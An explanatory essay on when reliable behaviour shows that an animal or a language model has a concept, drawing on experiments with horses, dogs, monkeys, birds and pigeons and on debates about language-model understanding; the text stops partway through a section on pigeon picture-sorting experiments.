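# When does reliable behaviour show that an animal or a language model has a concept?

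## The question: does a horse that fears the smell of bears know what a bear is?

A concept is whatever lets a thinker think about a kind of thing as that kind, such as bears as bears or debts as debts. Philosophers have long argued over whether animals without language have any concepts, and psychologists and ethologists (biologists who study animal behaviour) have tried to find out by experiment. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reopened the argument because, unlike these animals, they handle words with ease, but they have no obvious contact with the things the words are about. Both disputes are difficult because having a concept, or concept possession, is different from behaving in some situations as if one had it, and behaviour is mostly what observers can see.

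A hypothetical horse seems to be afraid of bears. It snorts and bolts when it comes across bear droppings, when it reaches the mouth of an empty bear den, and when its owner approaches in a coat that has lain overnight on a bearskin. Each time, the snort alarms the herd, and the herd runs too. The horse reacts this way to every trace of bear but ignores deer droppings. Does it know what a bear is?

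### Three descriptions of one horse

At least three descriptions fit everything in the story. In the simplest, the horse reacts to a smell. Certain compounds reach its nose and it runs, and nothing in the horse represents the animal that left them. In a richer description, the horse reacts to danger. The smell puts it into the same state of alarm that a wolf or a grass fire would. In the third, the horse recognises a bear as a bear. It takes the smell as a sign of one particular kind of animal, which it could also encounter in other ways.

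Another test is to put a real bear in plain view, silent and downwind, so that the horse can see it but not smell it. If the horse reacts only to the smell, it should go on grazing. If it reacts to danger, the result depends on what else alarms it. A large moving shape may be enough, but then the horse would bolt in the same way from any other large moving shape, and nothing would connect this one with yesterday's droppings. If the horse recognises bears as bears, and knows what they look like, it should treat the bear in view much as it treats fresh scent. It should also use what it has learned by smell when it looks for bears, so a horse that has smelled bear by the river all week should watch the river.

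Showing the horse a silent bear that it cannot smell is a better test than giving it more droppings to smell, but neither result would be conclusive. If the horse bolts, it may have separate reactions to the smell and the shape, with nothing connecting them. If it keeps grazing, it may have the concept but never have learned what bears look like, just as a person who knows bears only from tracks and stories might fail to recognise one across a valley.

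An observation E favours description A over description B only to the extent that E is more probable if A is true, that is, to the extent that the ratio P(E | A) / P(E | B) exceeds 1. On all three descriptions the horse is almost certain to bolt at droppings, so the ratio is close to 1 for any two of them, and the hundredth pile is no more useful than the tenth. Repetition shows that the reaction is no accident, but not what the horse is reacting to. The silent bear is a better test because the probability that the horse bolts differs between the descriptions, though how much it differs depends on what this horse has had the chance to learn.

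### Discrimination, generalisation and concepts

The word "bear" is a general term that applies to many things of the same kind, whereas "Bruno" might name a single bear. Someone who has mastered the word "bear" can apply it to an unfamiliar bear. They can also use it when no bear is present, such as to ask whether there are bears in Norway or to deny that a bear took the honey. The horse has no words, so the question is whether anything in the horse functions in a comparable way.

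Discrimination falls short of having a concept. It means responding one way to members of a class and another way to everything else, as the horse does with bear and deer droppings. Stimulus generalisation, which means giving a learned response to new inputs because they resemble the old ones, does not add much. Suppose the horse learned its fear from bear droppings and then bolts at the smell of a bear's coat. The coat is new to the horse, but it carries much the same compounds as the droppings.

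In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, Allen and Hauser (1991) describe a person who is taught to pick distributors, which pass current to each spark plug in turn, out of a heap of engine parts by their shape. The person may get every one right without knowing what a distributor is. Someone who knows what distributors do can also accept one with an unfamiliar shape or reject a lookalike. Allen and Hauser use this difference to separate recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. Recognising an X takes only some way of sorting Xs from other things, and any property will do if it happens to go with being an X in the surroundings at hand. Recognising something as an X takes a representation of Xs that abstracts from the perceptible features used to spot them. They set aside concepts such as red and square, which are closer to perception.

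The ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* is a real example similar to the horse. Its workers carry dead nestmates to refuse piles. The biologist E. O. Wilson, whom Allen and Hauser quote, reported that they also carry off bits of paper bearing an extract of ant corpse, and almost any object daubed with oleic acid. They even remove living nestmates daubed with the acid. In an ordinary nest, oleic acid and death occur together, so Allen and Hauser accepted that the ants recognise dead ants but denied that they recognise them as dead.

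The horse's mistake about the coat is roughly like the ant's mistake about the daubed paper, but the horse's behaviour is harder to interpret. Worker ants haul away a daubed living ant even though it presumably shows plenty of signs of life. The horse at the empty den ignores no comparable evidence. Fresh scent is good evidence that a bear is close, and a hiker who knew what a bear is might leave just as quickly. The mistake about the coat is also weak evidence that the horse lacks the concept, since people who have a concept can still be fooled by decoys. It would be more informative to see how the horse reacts after it has encountered twenty such coats and no bear.

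### What having a concept might consist in

So far "concept" has stood for whatever the person sorting distributors by shape lacks. Theories of what that is fall into three broad families.

Some philosophers think a concept is an ability or a set of abilities. On this view, having the concept of a bear means being able to tell bears from other animals, act suitably towards them, and perhaps reason about them. Philosophers then disagree about which abilities are required and how many, and the requirements could be very low. In *Animal concepts*, Allen (1998) asked whether classical conditioning, the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a signal for food, already entails having simple concepts. If it does, a horse that learned its fear in this way has some sort of concept, though hardly the one English speakers express with "bear".

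Most cognitive scientists think of concepts as internal representations that stand for something and guide what the thinker does. Fitch (2019), in *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language*, adopted the definition of a concept as "a nonlinguistic psychological representation of a class of entities in the world". On this view, two horses could have behaved alike in every encounter with bears so far even if only one of them has such a representation. Fitch also warned against inferring an animal's concepts from its signals. Honeybees remember for days which flower colours provided food, but the dance they use to direct one another to food doesn't convey colour. Similarly, a horse that snorts identically at bears and wolves may still represent them differently.

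The remaining family of views ties a concept to its inferential role, meaning the inferences that lead to a judgement and those that follow from it. Someone who thinks "that is a bear" should be ready to conclude that it is an animal, and should take claw marks on a tree as a reason to think that a bear has passed. On this view concepts come in clusters, which makes it harder to credit animals with them. Allen (2001), in *Cognitive Relatives and Moral Relations*, described how critics raise this objection about pigeons that have learned to sort photographs of trees. The human concept of a tree is connected to the concepts of plant, trunk, root and leaf, and even to the technical notions of xylem and phloem (the tissues that carry water and sap), and a pigeon may have none of these. Allen replied that people vary too, and that philosophers talk loosely of "the concept of tree" as if all humans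 shared one. This is a good reply about xylem, since most people lack that concept, but it is less helpful for a creature that draws no inferences about trees at all.

The boundaries between the families are not sharp. Fitch works with representations, but he allowed that definitions best capture some concepts, prototypes others, and abilities to discriminate or act still others. *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* cautions, in the author's reply, against using the human case as the standard: a feature may be systematic and important in how people think with concepts without being necessary for having one. Still, the families differ on the horse. By the standard of abilities, it has a small share of what a full concept of a bear would involve. The story leaves open whether the horse has the right sort of representation, and the horse has not yet shown any inference.

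### When it is reasonable to attribute a concept

Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, separated the question of what it is for an animal to possess a concept from the question of when it is reasonable to attribute one. On this view, experimenters can look for evidence of concepts before philosophers agree on what possessing one involves. Allen compared this to evidence of murder. A victim's blood on a pair of socks is good evidence against their owner, but having bloody socks is not part of what it is to be a murderer, since some murderers have clean socks and some people have bloody ones for innocent reasons. He likewise proposed three behavioural conditions, concerning an animal's capacity to notice and correct its own errors, as grounds for attributing a concept and not as a definition of possessing one.

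Researchers who study animal minds don't agree on what a concept is, so their choice of evidence already favours some view of concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) makes this point about operational definitions in general, which specify the behaviour or bodily reaction an experimenter must observe. Some scientists, for example, count the spread of an emotion from one animal to another as enough for empathy. That presupposes one account of empathy and rules out others, on which sharing the emotion is irrelevant. A test for concepts can likewise go wrong by presupposing one account of what a concept is.

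Evidence can still help decide whether a horse has the concept, because the rival theories overlap. Suppose a horse runs from the scent of bears, and nothing else about bears ever makes any difference to it. It lacks most of the relevant abilities, no state in it need stand for bears, and it draws no inferences about them. All three families of theory therefore imply that it has no concept of a bear, unless the bar is set at its very lowest. A second horse connects the smell of bears with their look and sound, stops minding the coat while still fearing bears, and avoids the berry patch in the weeks when bears feed there. This horse has a better claim to the concept under all three families, and an observer can know that without knowing which theory is true. It remains disputed how much of this a creature must do to have the concept, and whether a creature without language can have it at all.

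Many scientists would add a rule for the cases in between. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that one should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Under this rule, now called Morgan's Canon, one should explain the horse's fear as a response to the smell alone. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers deny that a simpler explanation of animal behaviour is more likely to be true, since natural selection does not reliably produce the simplest mechanism. They also point out that there are several kinds of simplicity, which can conflict. In the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others can see, both sides claimed to have the simpler account. The same could happen with the horse. If it flees only from the scent, the obvious explanation is a single link from smell to flight. If it also flees from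 the sight, the growl and the tracks, one can posit four separate links or a single representation of bears that all four cues activate, and it is no longer clear which is simpler.

### The mirror case: a word without a bear

A language model is in the opposite situation to the horse. It uses the word "bear" correctly in many sentences, about hibernation, salmon and what to do with food at a campsite, but it has never encountered a bear or had to run from one. Many current models take images as well as text, so they may have processed photographs of bears.

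The model learns to use the word through training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines. A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token given those before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", "be" should get the highest probability. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error of these predictions, over a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it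 converses and tends to give helpful, honest and harmless replies. To write, the model predicts a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The best-known argument for doubting that a language model learns what a bear is, rather than only how the word is used, comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper imagines an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. The octopus is brilliant at statistics but knows nothing of life on land. It learns to predict one castaway's replies so well that it can take his place, and it handles small talk smoothly. Then the other castaway, who is being chased by a bear and is holding a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus must fail to help her because it cannot connect words with things. They gave the same plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not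 going to get away with this!"

The octopus argument has aged badly as a forecast about behaviour. Millière and Buckner write that current models can converse fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human in conversation. A defender of the argument can reply that these models were trained on far more text than two castaways could ever produce, as well as on people's rankings of their answers. That is true and explains the models' success, but it doesn't settle what the success is evidence of. Bender and Koller's underlying claim was about meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and something outside language, and good advice about bears does not by itself refute that claim.

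*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) states the sceptical claim more formally. It describes two communities in very different worlds that share a vocabulary W and a table P of the probabilities with which one word follows another, but whose sets of concepts, K and K′, have no member in common. A model that learns only from W and P receives the same material from either community, so, according to the argument, nothing in that material could determine whether a word refers to a concept in K or in K′. The reasoning is sound if two such worlds are possible. The argument assumes that they are, but it is much less clear that a world without bears, or anything like them, could generate every pattern in which "bear" occurs across trillions of words.

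On the other side, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports experiments in which a model is given a verbal description of a thing and has to supply the term for it. The tests covered thousands of concepts of everyday objects, and the researchers took the results to show that relations among words can capture much of what people know about things. The model can do the task, but it may be relying on definitions, which are common in training text, so there is a rival explanation, as with the horse and the coat.

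Theories of concepts also divide over whether language models understand. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a machine may understand according to accounts that look to abilities, if it behaves well enough and succeeds on benchmarks, but fail to understand according to accounts that require suitable internal representations. The training objective doesn't settle the question either. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that this is all the model does. They also insist that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence, the underlying capacity that a task is meant to measure. A model may answer correctly because the test questions, or close variants, were in its training text, or because some shallow pattern of words happens to go with the right answer. It may also fail for reasons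 unconnected with the capacity. They recommend using new, carefully controlled test items and examining the internal mechanisms that produce the answers.

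## Reactions to predators and to alarm calls

No published experiment seems to have tested how horses react to the scent of bears, but researchers have exposed horses to the smell, sound and sight of wolves, and dogs to the smell of bears. Most of these experiments present one cue at a time and record whether the animal's behaviour or heart rate changes. They can show what triggers a reaction, but researchers have to combine cues or present them in sequence to learn whether an animal connects one with another. The best experiments of that kind are on wild monkeys and small birds, which react to one another's alarm calls.

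### The smell of wolves and bears

Real horses are calmer about the smell of predators than the horse in the story. Christensen and Rundgren titled their 2008 paper *Predator odour per se does not frighten domestic horses*. According to Rørvang, Nielsen and McLean (2020), in *Sensory Abilities of Horses and Their Importance for Equitation Science*, the horses became vigilant when they smelled wolf urine, but their heart rates were higher when the experimenters combined a predator's odour with a loud noise than when they used either alone. Rørvang and colleagues suggest that the odour makes a horse react more strongly to whatever else frightens it, which may be one reason horses sometimes shy so abruptly.

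Horses also become vigilant at the smell of eucalyptus oil, so they may be interested in wolf urine only because it smells strange. Their reaction to wolf urine combined with a noise is more suggestive, but other odours can make horses jumpy too. In *Human emotional odours influence horses’ behaviour and physiology* (2026), researchers let horses smell the sweat of frightened people. Scientific American reported that when the team opened an umbrella near a bucket of food, these horses startled more strongly and had higher heart rates than horses that had smelled anything else. They also touched an unfamiliar object less often and stared at it from a distance. Since human sweat is not a sign of a wolf, perhaps wolf urine also just puts horses on edge, so that anything sudden alarms them more.

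The closest evidence on reactions to bears comes from dogs. In *Fears from the past?*, Samuel, Arnesen and colleagues (2020) tested 55 dogs in Norway with brown bear dung and 27 dogs in England with lynx dung. Each dog entered a room with three identical bowls of dog food and sausage. Each bowl had a dish in front of it, covered with perforated paper that let the smell out but hid the contents. One dish held the predator's dung, another held beaver dung and the third held water. The researchers timed how long the dog spent within 40 centimetres of each bowl and compared its heart rate there with its resting heart rate.

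| Average per dog | Bear trials (55 dogs) | Lynx trials (27 dogs) |
|---|---|---|
| Time near predator dung | 32 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time near beaver dung | 57 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Time near water | 54 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Rise in heart rate near predator dung | 30% | 29% |
| Rise in heart rate near beaver dung | 7% | 8% |
| Rise in heart rate near water | 3% | 3% |

Novelty can't be the whole explanation. The English dogs had no experience of beavers either, but they stayed near the beaver dung more than twice as long as near the lynx dung. Some prey animals detect carnivores by the sulphurous compounds that digested meat leaves in dung, but the bears had been eating mainly berries and other plants. Samuel and colleagues concluded that the dogs' reaction is innate. But some dung may just be more pungent or unpleasant to dogs. The only harmless animals in the comparison were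 beavers, which eat bark and water plants. Dung from a harmless omnivore would have been a harder test.

Even if the reaction is innate, the dogs may not have taken the dung as a sign of bears in particular. Their heart rates rose by almost exactly as much in response to the smell of lynx. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of dogs were in different countries and buildings, but one would expect similar rises if both smells set off the same alarm. Eighteen of the dogs in the bear trials had come across bears or their scent before, and they did not differ significantly from the rest. A dog that thought of bears as a kind of animal might have become more or less afraid after meeting one. With only 18 such dogs, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

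### Howls, growls and silent films

In *The intensity of physiological and behavioral responses of horses to predator vocalizations*, Janczarek, Stachurska and colleagues (2020) played wolf howls and leopard growls to 19 horses in a paddock. Each recording lasted five minutes, with ten minutes of quiet before and after. The horses' heart rates rose during the recordings and fell again afterwards. In the group that reacted most, the average rose from 57 to 75 beats per minute during the leopard growls. In the first half-minute, ten of the 19 horses turned their heads towards the howls and 17 towards the growls. Three snorted in alarm at the leopard, and none at the wolf. No horse fled, and the researchers thought the horses were more interested than frightened.

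Janczarek and colleagues had expected the opposite ranking, because the ancestors of these Polish horses lived alongside wolves and mostly never met leopards. They suggest that an unknown predator may be more frightening than one the animal's ancestors knew, or that the two sounds differ in some way that matters to horses. The experiment compared the predators with silence and with each other, so it can't show that a harmless but equally strange sound would have had less effect. Mad Barn, a horse-nutrition company, summarises an experiment on semi-feral Exmoor ponies that included such a sound. If the summary is right, 70% of the ponies became alert at recordings of wolves and of rutting deer. Since deer don't prey on ponies, part of the reaction to wolves may be ordinary attention to a large animal nearby.

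A comparison between breeds makes novelty a less convincing explanation. Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Steklis (2025) recount in *Nay to Prey* that Janczarek's team also played recordings of wolves, jackals and leopards to Arabians and to Konik horses, a Polish breed. None of the horses had ever faced these predators. The Horse's *Modern Horses 'Remember' Their Original Predators' Voices* reports that the Koniks showed fear mainly at the wolves, while the Arabians reacted more strongly to the leopard. If novelty or harshness had determined the reaction, both breeds should have reacted most to the same recording. Breeding could have left each breed with its own sensitivity to certain sounds, but a horse could inherit alarm at howling without inheriting or learning anything else about wolves.

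The silent, downwind bear in the previous section was meant to test sight alone, and a silent film of wolves comes close to that test. In *Recognition of unfamiliar predators in domestic horses through only visual predator cues* (2026), Hofacker, Sebunia and colleagues showed 18 horses at Ohio State University a one-minute film with 20 seconds each of wombats grazing, wolves fighting and wolves grooming one another. The horses' heart rates averaged 51 beats per minute at rest, 56 during the wombats, 64 during the fighting wolves and 66 during the grooming wolves. The difference between wolves and wombats was statistically significant. The researchers found no difference in outward signs of stress such as swishing tails and flared nostrils. A handler held each horse by a rope, so the experiment could not show whether the horses would have fled.

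The grooming wolves had at least as much effect as the fighting wolves, so violent movement doesn't explain the result. The order of the films is a more serious problem, because every horse saw the wombats before any wolves. The horses may have become more tense the longer they stood at the screen, or the sudden change of scene may have startled them. Hofacker and colleagues found no effect of order, but they could only compare the half of the horses that saw the fight first with the half that saw the grooming first. The films also showed more wolves than wombats, and many of the wolves had white coats, which could matter because horses' eyes are sensitive to differences in brightness. The team could not rule out that some of the horses had met dogs or coyotes earlier in life.

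Showing the wolves first to half the horses, and adding several harmless species, would remove most of these doubts. If the result held up, it would mean that horses can tell wolves from other animals by sight. Separate experiments, mostly on different horses, would then have shown that horses react to wolves through sight, hearing and smell. None of these results shows that a horse connects the animal on the screen with the howl or the urine.

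### What the ants lack

The ants that carry off living nestmates daubed with oleic acid show why that connection matters. E. O. Wilson reports that a worker that finds a decomposing corpse usually inspects it by touching it repeatedly with her antennae before she carries it off. But as Allen and Hauser point out, ants have no indication of death that is independent of oleic acid. She can therefore learn from the inspection only whether the acid is there.

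People can recognise death from many signs, and they can change their minds about how strong each sign is as evidence. They once treated a missing pulse as proof of death, but since the introduction of cardiopulmonary resuscitation they have treated it only as evidence. Allen and Hauser attribute this flexibility to the kind of abstract representation that the ants lack, which also allows people to reason about death when no corpse is present. They therefore proposed looking for animals that can get the same information through different senses and use it in a range of situations, and for animals that revise what they treat as evidence after a mistake.

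Horses meet part of this standard with one another. Rørvang and colleagues describe experiments in which a horse saw a horse it knew and then heard a recorded call. If the call came from a different horse, the listener responded sooner and looked towards the sound for longer than if the call matched the horse it had seen. Horses did the same with people they knew. They seem to have expected the individual they had just seen to sound a certain way, and separate reactions to the sight and the sound would not produce that expectation. These experiments test recognition of individuals, which is closer to knowing Bruno than to knowing what a bear is. A comparable test for kinds might show a horse a wolf it had never seen before and then play either a wolf's howl or a leopard's growl. Horses that had never met either predator would have no reason to expect one sound over the other, so the test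 would need horses with some experience of both.

### Alarm calls in monkeys

When the horse in the story snorts, the rest of the herd runs. The other horses might run from any sudden snort, so their flight doesn't show that the snort conveys anything about bears. Vervets, small African monkeys, are more interesting because they have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes.

For *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) recorded vervet monkeys' alarm calls in Kenya and played them back through hidden loudspeakers when no predator was around. Vervets on the ground tended to run into the trees when they heard a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. The kind of response still depended on the type of call when the researchers varied the length and loudness of the recordings, which suggests that the calls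 convey more than how frightened the caller is.

The playbacks show that a call is enough to produce the right response without a predator. But the vervets could just have three habits, one for each sound. A hotel guest can learn to leave the building when one bell rings and go to dinner when another does, without knowing who rings them or why. How vervets come to use the calls doesn't settle the matter either. Infants gave eagle alarms at many kinds of bird and snake alarms at various snakelike objects, whereas adults called mainly at martial eagles and pythons. The monkeys' discrimination therefore improves with age, but that doesn't show that they have a concept.

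Other playback experiments suggest that vervets connect what they hear with what they know. Allen and Hauser describe how Cheney and Seyfarth played an infant's distress call from a hidden loudspeaker to a group that included its mother. The other females looked towards the mother, who had made no sound. A fixed response to screams would have made them look towards the loudspeaker, whereas they had to know whose infant was calling to look at the mother.

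In *Assessment of meaning and the detection of unreliable signals by vervet monkeys* (1988), Cheney and Seyfarth asked whether vervets compare calls by their sound or by what they are about. They used habituation, the gradual loss of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Vervets have two different-sounding calls, the "wrr" and the "chutter", that they use when they meet a neighbouring group. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when no neighbours were about, until the listeners largely stopped responding. When they then played the same monkey's chutter, the listeners took little notice of that either, but they did respond to another monkey's chutter. The listeners also kept responding to a monkey's eagle alarm after they had got used to the same monkey's false leopard alarms.

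So the listeners' loss of interest in one call carried over to another only when both calls came from the same monkey and were about the same thing. The listeners seem to have learned that a particular monkey was unreliable about neighbours. A simpler possibility is that the two calls usually occur in the same encounters, and the monkeys had come to treat them as interchangeable. Even then, the listeners would have had to keep track of who was calling.

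Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, used the sounds of the predators themselves. They worked with Diana monkeys, which live in the forests of West Africa and have separate alarm calls for eagles and leopards. The male's alarms sound unlike the females' and unlike the predators. The researchers hid a loudspeaker near a wild group and played a first recording, the prime. After five minutes of silence they played a second recording, the probe, and counted the alarm calls that the females gave in response. When the probe was the shriek of an eagle, the results had this pattern:

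| Prime | Probe, five minutes later | Females' alarm calls at the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle's shriek | Eagle's shriek | Few |
| Male's eagle alarm | Eagle's shriek | Few |
| Male's leopard alarm | Eagle's shriek | Many |

The first row is a baseline. The females had already called at the first shriek, so they called little when a second came from the same place. The second row is the most important. A male's eagle alarm sounds nothing like an eagle, but after hearing it the females responded to the shriek as if they had already heard an eagle. In the third row, the male's leopard alarm had no such effect, which shows that the females were not just tired of calling or used to loud noises. The experiment also worked with the predators swapped, using a leopard's growl as the probe.

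### Is fear enough to explain it?

Two separate states of fear, one for eagles and one for leopards, can explain the Diana monkeys' behaviour without crediting them with any thought about eagles. The shriek and the male's eagle alarm both trigger the fear of eagles. After either sound, that fear is already active, or the monkey has begun to get used to it, so a later shriek adds little. A leopard alarm triggers only the fear of leopards, so a later shriek has its full effect. The explanation needs two states because, with only a general fear of predators, the leopard alarm should also have reduced the response to the shriek.

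The proposed fear state is probably not a real alternative to a representation of eagles. It is specific to eagles, several cues that sound nothing alike can activate it, and it controls what the monkey does next. These are some of the features expected of an internal representation. The best reason for calling it mere fear is that it may do nothing except make the monkey call and take cover. If so, it stores no information about eagles that the monkey could use in a new situation. The two descriptions give different predictions when the same cue has to lead to different behaviour, or when a call has to prepare the listener for something other than the usual escape.

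Zuberbühler (2000), in *Causal cognition in a non-human primate*, tested how Diana monkeys respond to the same alarm call in different circumstances. Guinea fowl in the monkeys' forests give this call at leopards and sometimes at people, and monkeys that hear it usually respond as if a leopard were nearby. Zuberbühler first led some groups of monkeys to believe that a leopard was nearby and others that a person was, then played a recording of the call to both. The two sets of groups responded differently. If the call were wired to the fear of leopards, it should have triggered that fear in both cases. The monkeys' response seems to have depended on what had probably alarmed the birds. One could instead say that the fear of people suppresses the fear of leopards, but that would be an extra assumption, made to fit this result.

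The result that is hardest to explain by fear alone comes from Japanese tits, small songbirds with a distinct alarm call for snakes. In *Alarm calls evoke a visual search image of a predator in birds* (2018), Suzuki played calls to wild tits while he pulled a short stick on a string up a tree trunk or along the ground, so that it moved like a snake. Tits that heard the snake alarm approached and inspected the stick. Most tits did not approach it when they heard other calls, or when they heard the snake alarm but the stick did not move like a snake.

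Fear doesn't explain why the call draws a bird towards a stick, or why it does so only when the stick moves like a snake. A frightened bird might instead flee, or become wary of everything that moves. Fear of snakes might make snake-like movement more noticeable, but then the call still affects what the bird is ready to see, which is what Suzuki claimed.

Still, the tits may have much less than a concept of a snake. The call could switch on an inherited template for a long, thin thing that moves in a certain way. That would connect a sound with an appearance, whereas Allen and Hauser asked for a representation that abstracts from appearances. It would be better evidence if a tit saw a snake go into a hollow tree, heard the alarm an hour later, and went to check the hollow. The hollow wouldn't look like a snake, so the bird would have to use what it knew about where the snake had gone. The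 equivalent for the horses in the herd would be to hear the snort and keep away from the river where they had smelled bear all week.

### Do alarm calls refer to predators?

Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler described the vervets' calls as semantic communication, which invites a comparison with words. Many researchers later preferred the more cautious term "functional reference". A call is functionally referential if animals give it mainly in response to one class of things, and if hearing it is enough to make others respond appropriately when they can't perceive the thing itself. A call can meet this definition whatever goes on in the mind of the caller or the listener. The definition also leaves open whether the eagle alarm is about eagles, danger from above or the need to take cover, which depends on what determines the content of a signal.

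Critics think that even the term "functionally referential" implies too much. Wheeler and Fischer argued in *Functionally referential signals* (2012) that researchers should drop it, because callers and listeners may be doing quite different things, and listeners often work out what a call means from the circumstances. Price and colleagues supported this view in *Vervets revisited* (2015), which analysed recordings of the monkeys that had made the idea famous. The vervets' calls did differ between predators, but they also gave similar calls during aggressive encounters with other vervets, so a vervet that hears such a call needs to know what else is happening. Scarantino and Clay replied in the same year, in *Contextually variable signals can be functionally referential*, that a call can still refer to something in a given context. That seems right, since the meaning of the word "bank" also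 depends on context. But the more a listener relies on context, the less its correct response reveals about the call.

The debate over reference is partly separate from the question of concepts. Fitch divides referring into two steps. When he sees a cat walk behind a tree, he first forms a representation of a cat behind a tree. He may then express it in English or German, or say nothing. He thinks a dog that sees the same cat and strains at its leash has taken essentially the same first step. People differ most from other animals in the second step, turning a thought into a public signal. On this view, people use words to express concepts, so words don't attach directly to things, and a listener who understands forms a similar concept.

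If Fitch is right, the study of calls can mislead, because a caller may use a call without having the concept that a human observer would use to translate it. Callers do have some control over their calls. Fitch notes that chickens and monkeys give certain calls only when suitable listeners are around, and that several kinds of bird give false alarms that frighten competitors away from food. The false alarms count against the view that a call is just an outburst of fear. But they don't show that the bird intends others to believe there is a predator, since it could have learned that calling is followed by food. Allen and Hauser point out that biologists who call such behaviour "deceit" often don't mean to attribute any mental state.

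*Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds* (Feeney and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 20 bird species on several continents give a similar whining call at brood parasites, such as cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Birds apparently don't have to learn to investigate when they hear the call, but they do have to learn which birds to direct it at. A young bird can therefore respond correctly before it knows anything about cuckoos, and responding may help it learn about them, because it arrives in time to see what the others are calling at.

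The opposite mistake, which Fitch illustrated with honeybees, is to assume that an animal lacks any concept it has no signal for. Chimpanzees, unlike vervets, are not known to have separate alarm calls for different predators, but hardly anyone believes that they have fewer concepts than vervets. Vervets also know things that their calls don't convey. They can keep track of group members they can't see, and they learn from other vervets to prefer food of a certain colour.

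Fitch's most striking example involves dolphins, which can remember lists of objects and carry out unfamiliar commands made up of several gestures. In experiments in the 1960s, two dolphins had to press paddles in the right order to get food, and only one of them could see the signal that showed whether to press left or right. When the experimenters blocked their view of each other, the dolphin that saw the signal could pass the information on only by sound. At first this appeared to work. But when the experimenters swapped the dolphins' roles, the pair failed completely, and when they changed which signal went with which paddle, they had to retrain the pair from scratch. Although each dolphin could tell left from right, neither had a way of telling the other which to choose. The researchers concluded that the dolphins had learned by trial and error to react to sounds that one of them happened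 to make.

This result supports Fitch, but it is also a reason for caution about alarm calls, because the dolphins' performance looked just like communication until a change of roles showed that it wasn't. Fitch's argument removes one reason for denying concepts to animals with few signals, but it doesn't show that these animals have concepts. His evidence for that comes mainly from experiments in which animals sort, match or compare things for a reward.

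## Sorting experiments with pictures

Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of trees, and they do it almost as well with photographs they have never seen before. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) reported experiments with pictures of trees, of water and of one particular woman. Other researchers have often cited these experiments as evidence that pigeons have concepts. But the birds may have relied on remembered pictures, a telltale visual feature or a general resemblance among the pictures. A suitable experiment could test these explanations because they predict different results.

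### Trees, water and one woman

Of the eleven pigeons, four were trained on trees, three on water and four on the woman. The researchers kept them at about 80% of their normal weight so they would work for food. In each daily session, a pigeon saw 80 slides in random order, for about 30 seconds each. Roughly half were positive, meaning they showed at least part of a tree (or some water, or the woman). While a positive slide was on the screen, pecking a key earned food at irregular intervals. Pecking during a negative slide earned nothing, and the slide stayed on until the bird had gone ten seconds without pecking.

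Cable took the photographs around New England in all four seasons. The tree experiment used 1,840 of them. The trees were near or far, and often off to one side or half hidden. The water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to a small puddle. Some negative slides showed things that resembled trees, such as a stalk of celery and a vine on a cement wall, or resembled water, such as shiny, smooth or blue surfaces. One negative slide in the third experiment showed the woman's husband wearing her scarf.

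After about 75 sessions, the pigeons were tested in ten sessions in which every picture was new. The researchers ranked the slides by how fast a pigeon pecked at each. They counted only the pecks before the first food arrived, since the food would have shown the pigeon that the slide was positive. From the ranks they estimated the probability that the bird would peck faster at a positive slide than at a negative one. The probability is 1 for a bird that sorts perfectly and 0.5 for a bird that can't tell the slides apart. It averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. At least three of the four pigeons in the tree experiment correctly treated the celery and the vine as negative.

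Herrnstein and colleagues worried that the birds might be responding to a flicker of light or a noise from the equipment rather than to the pictures. So they chose 80 new pictures that they themselves found easy and 80 that they found hard, such as scenes where trees were barely visible. On the hard pictures, nine of the 11 pigeons did little or no better than chance. On the easy pictures, four birds did better than usual, five did about as well as before, and two that had just struggled with the hard pictures did no better than chance. Despite these mixed results, the pigeons must have been looking at the pictures, and what made a picture hard for people often made it hard for pigeons too.

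### Memorised pictures

The pigeons did about as well in sessions with all-new pictures as in training sessions that mixed old and new ones. A pigeon that had only memorised which slides led to a reward would have to guess at new ones, so memory for particular slides can't be the whole explanation.

It does play a large part, though. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008), in *Concept Learning in Animals*, describe experiments in which pigeons had four keys to choose from, one each for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. A bird that guessed would be right 25% of the time. After training with ten pictures of each kind, pigeons scored 81% on those pictures but only 64% on new ones. In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of training pictures while keeping the number of daily trials the same:

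| Training pictures per category | Average days to reach 70% correct | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 27% |
| 4 | 11 | 45% |
| 12 | 22 | 62% |

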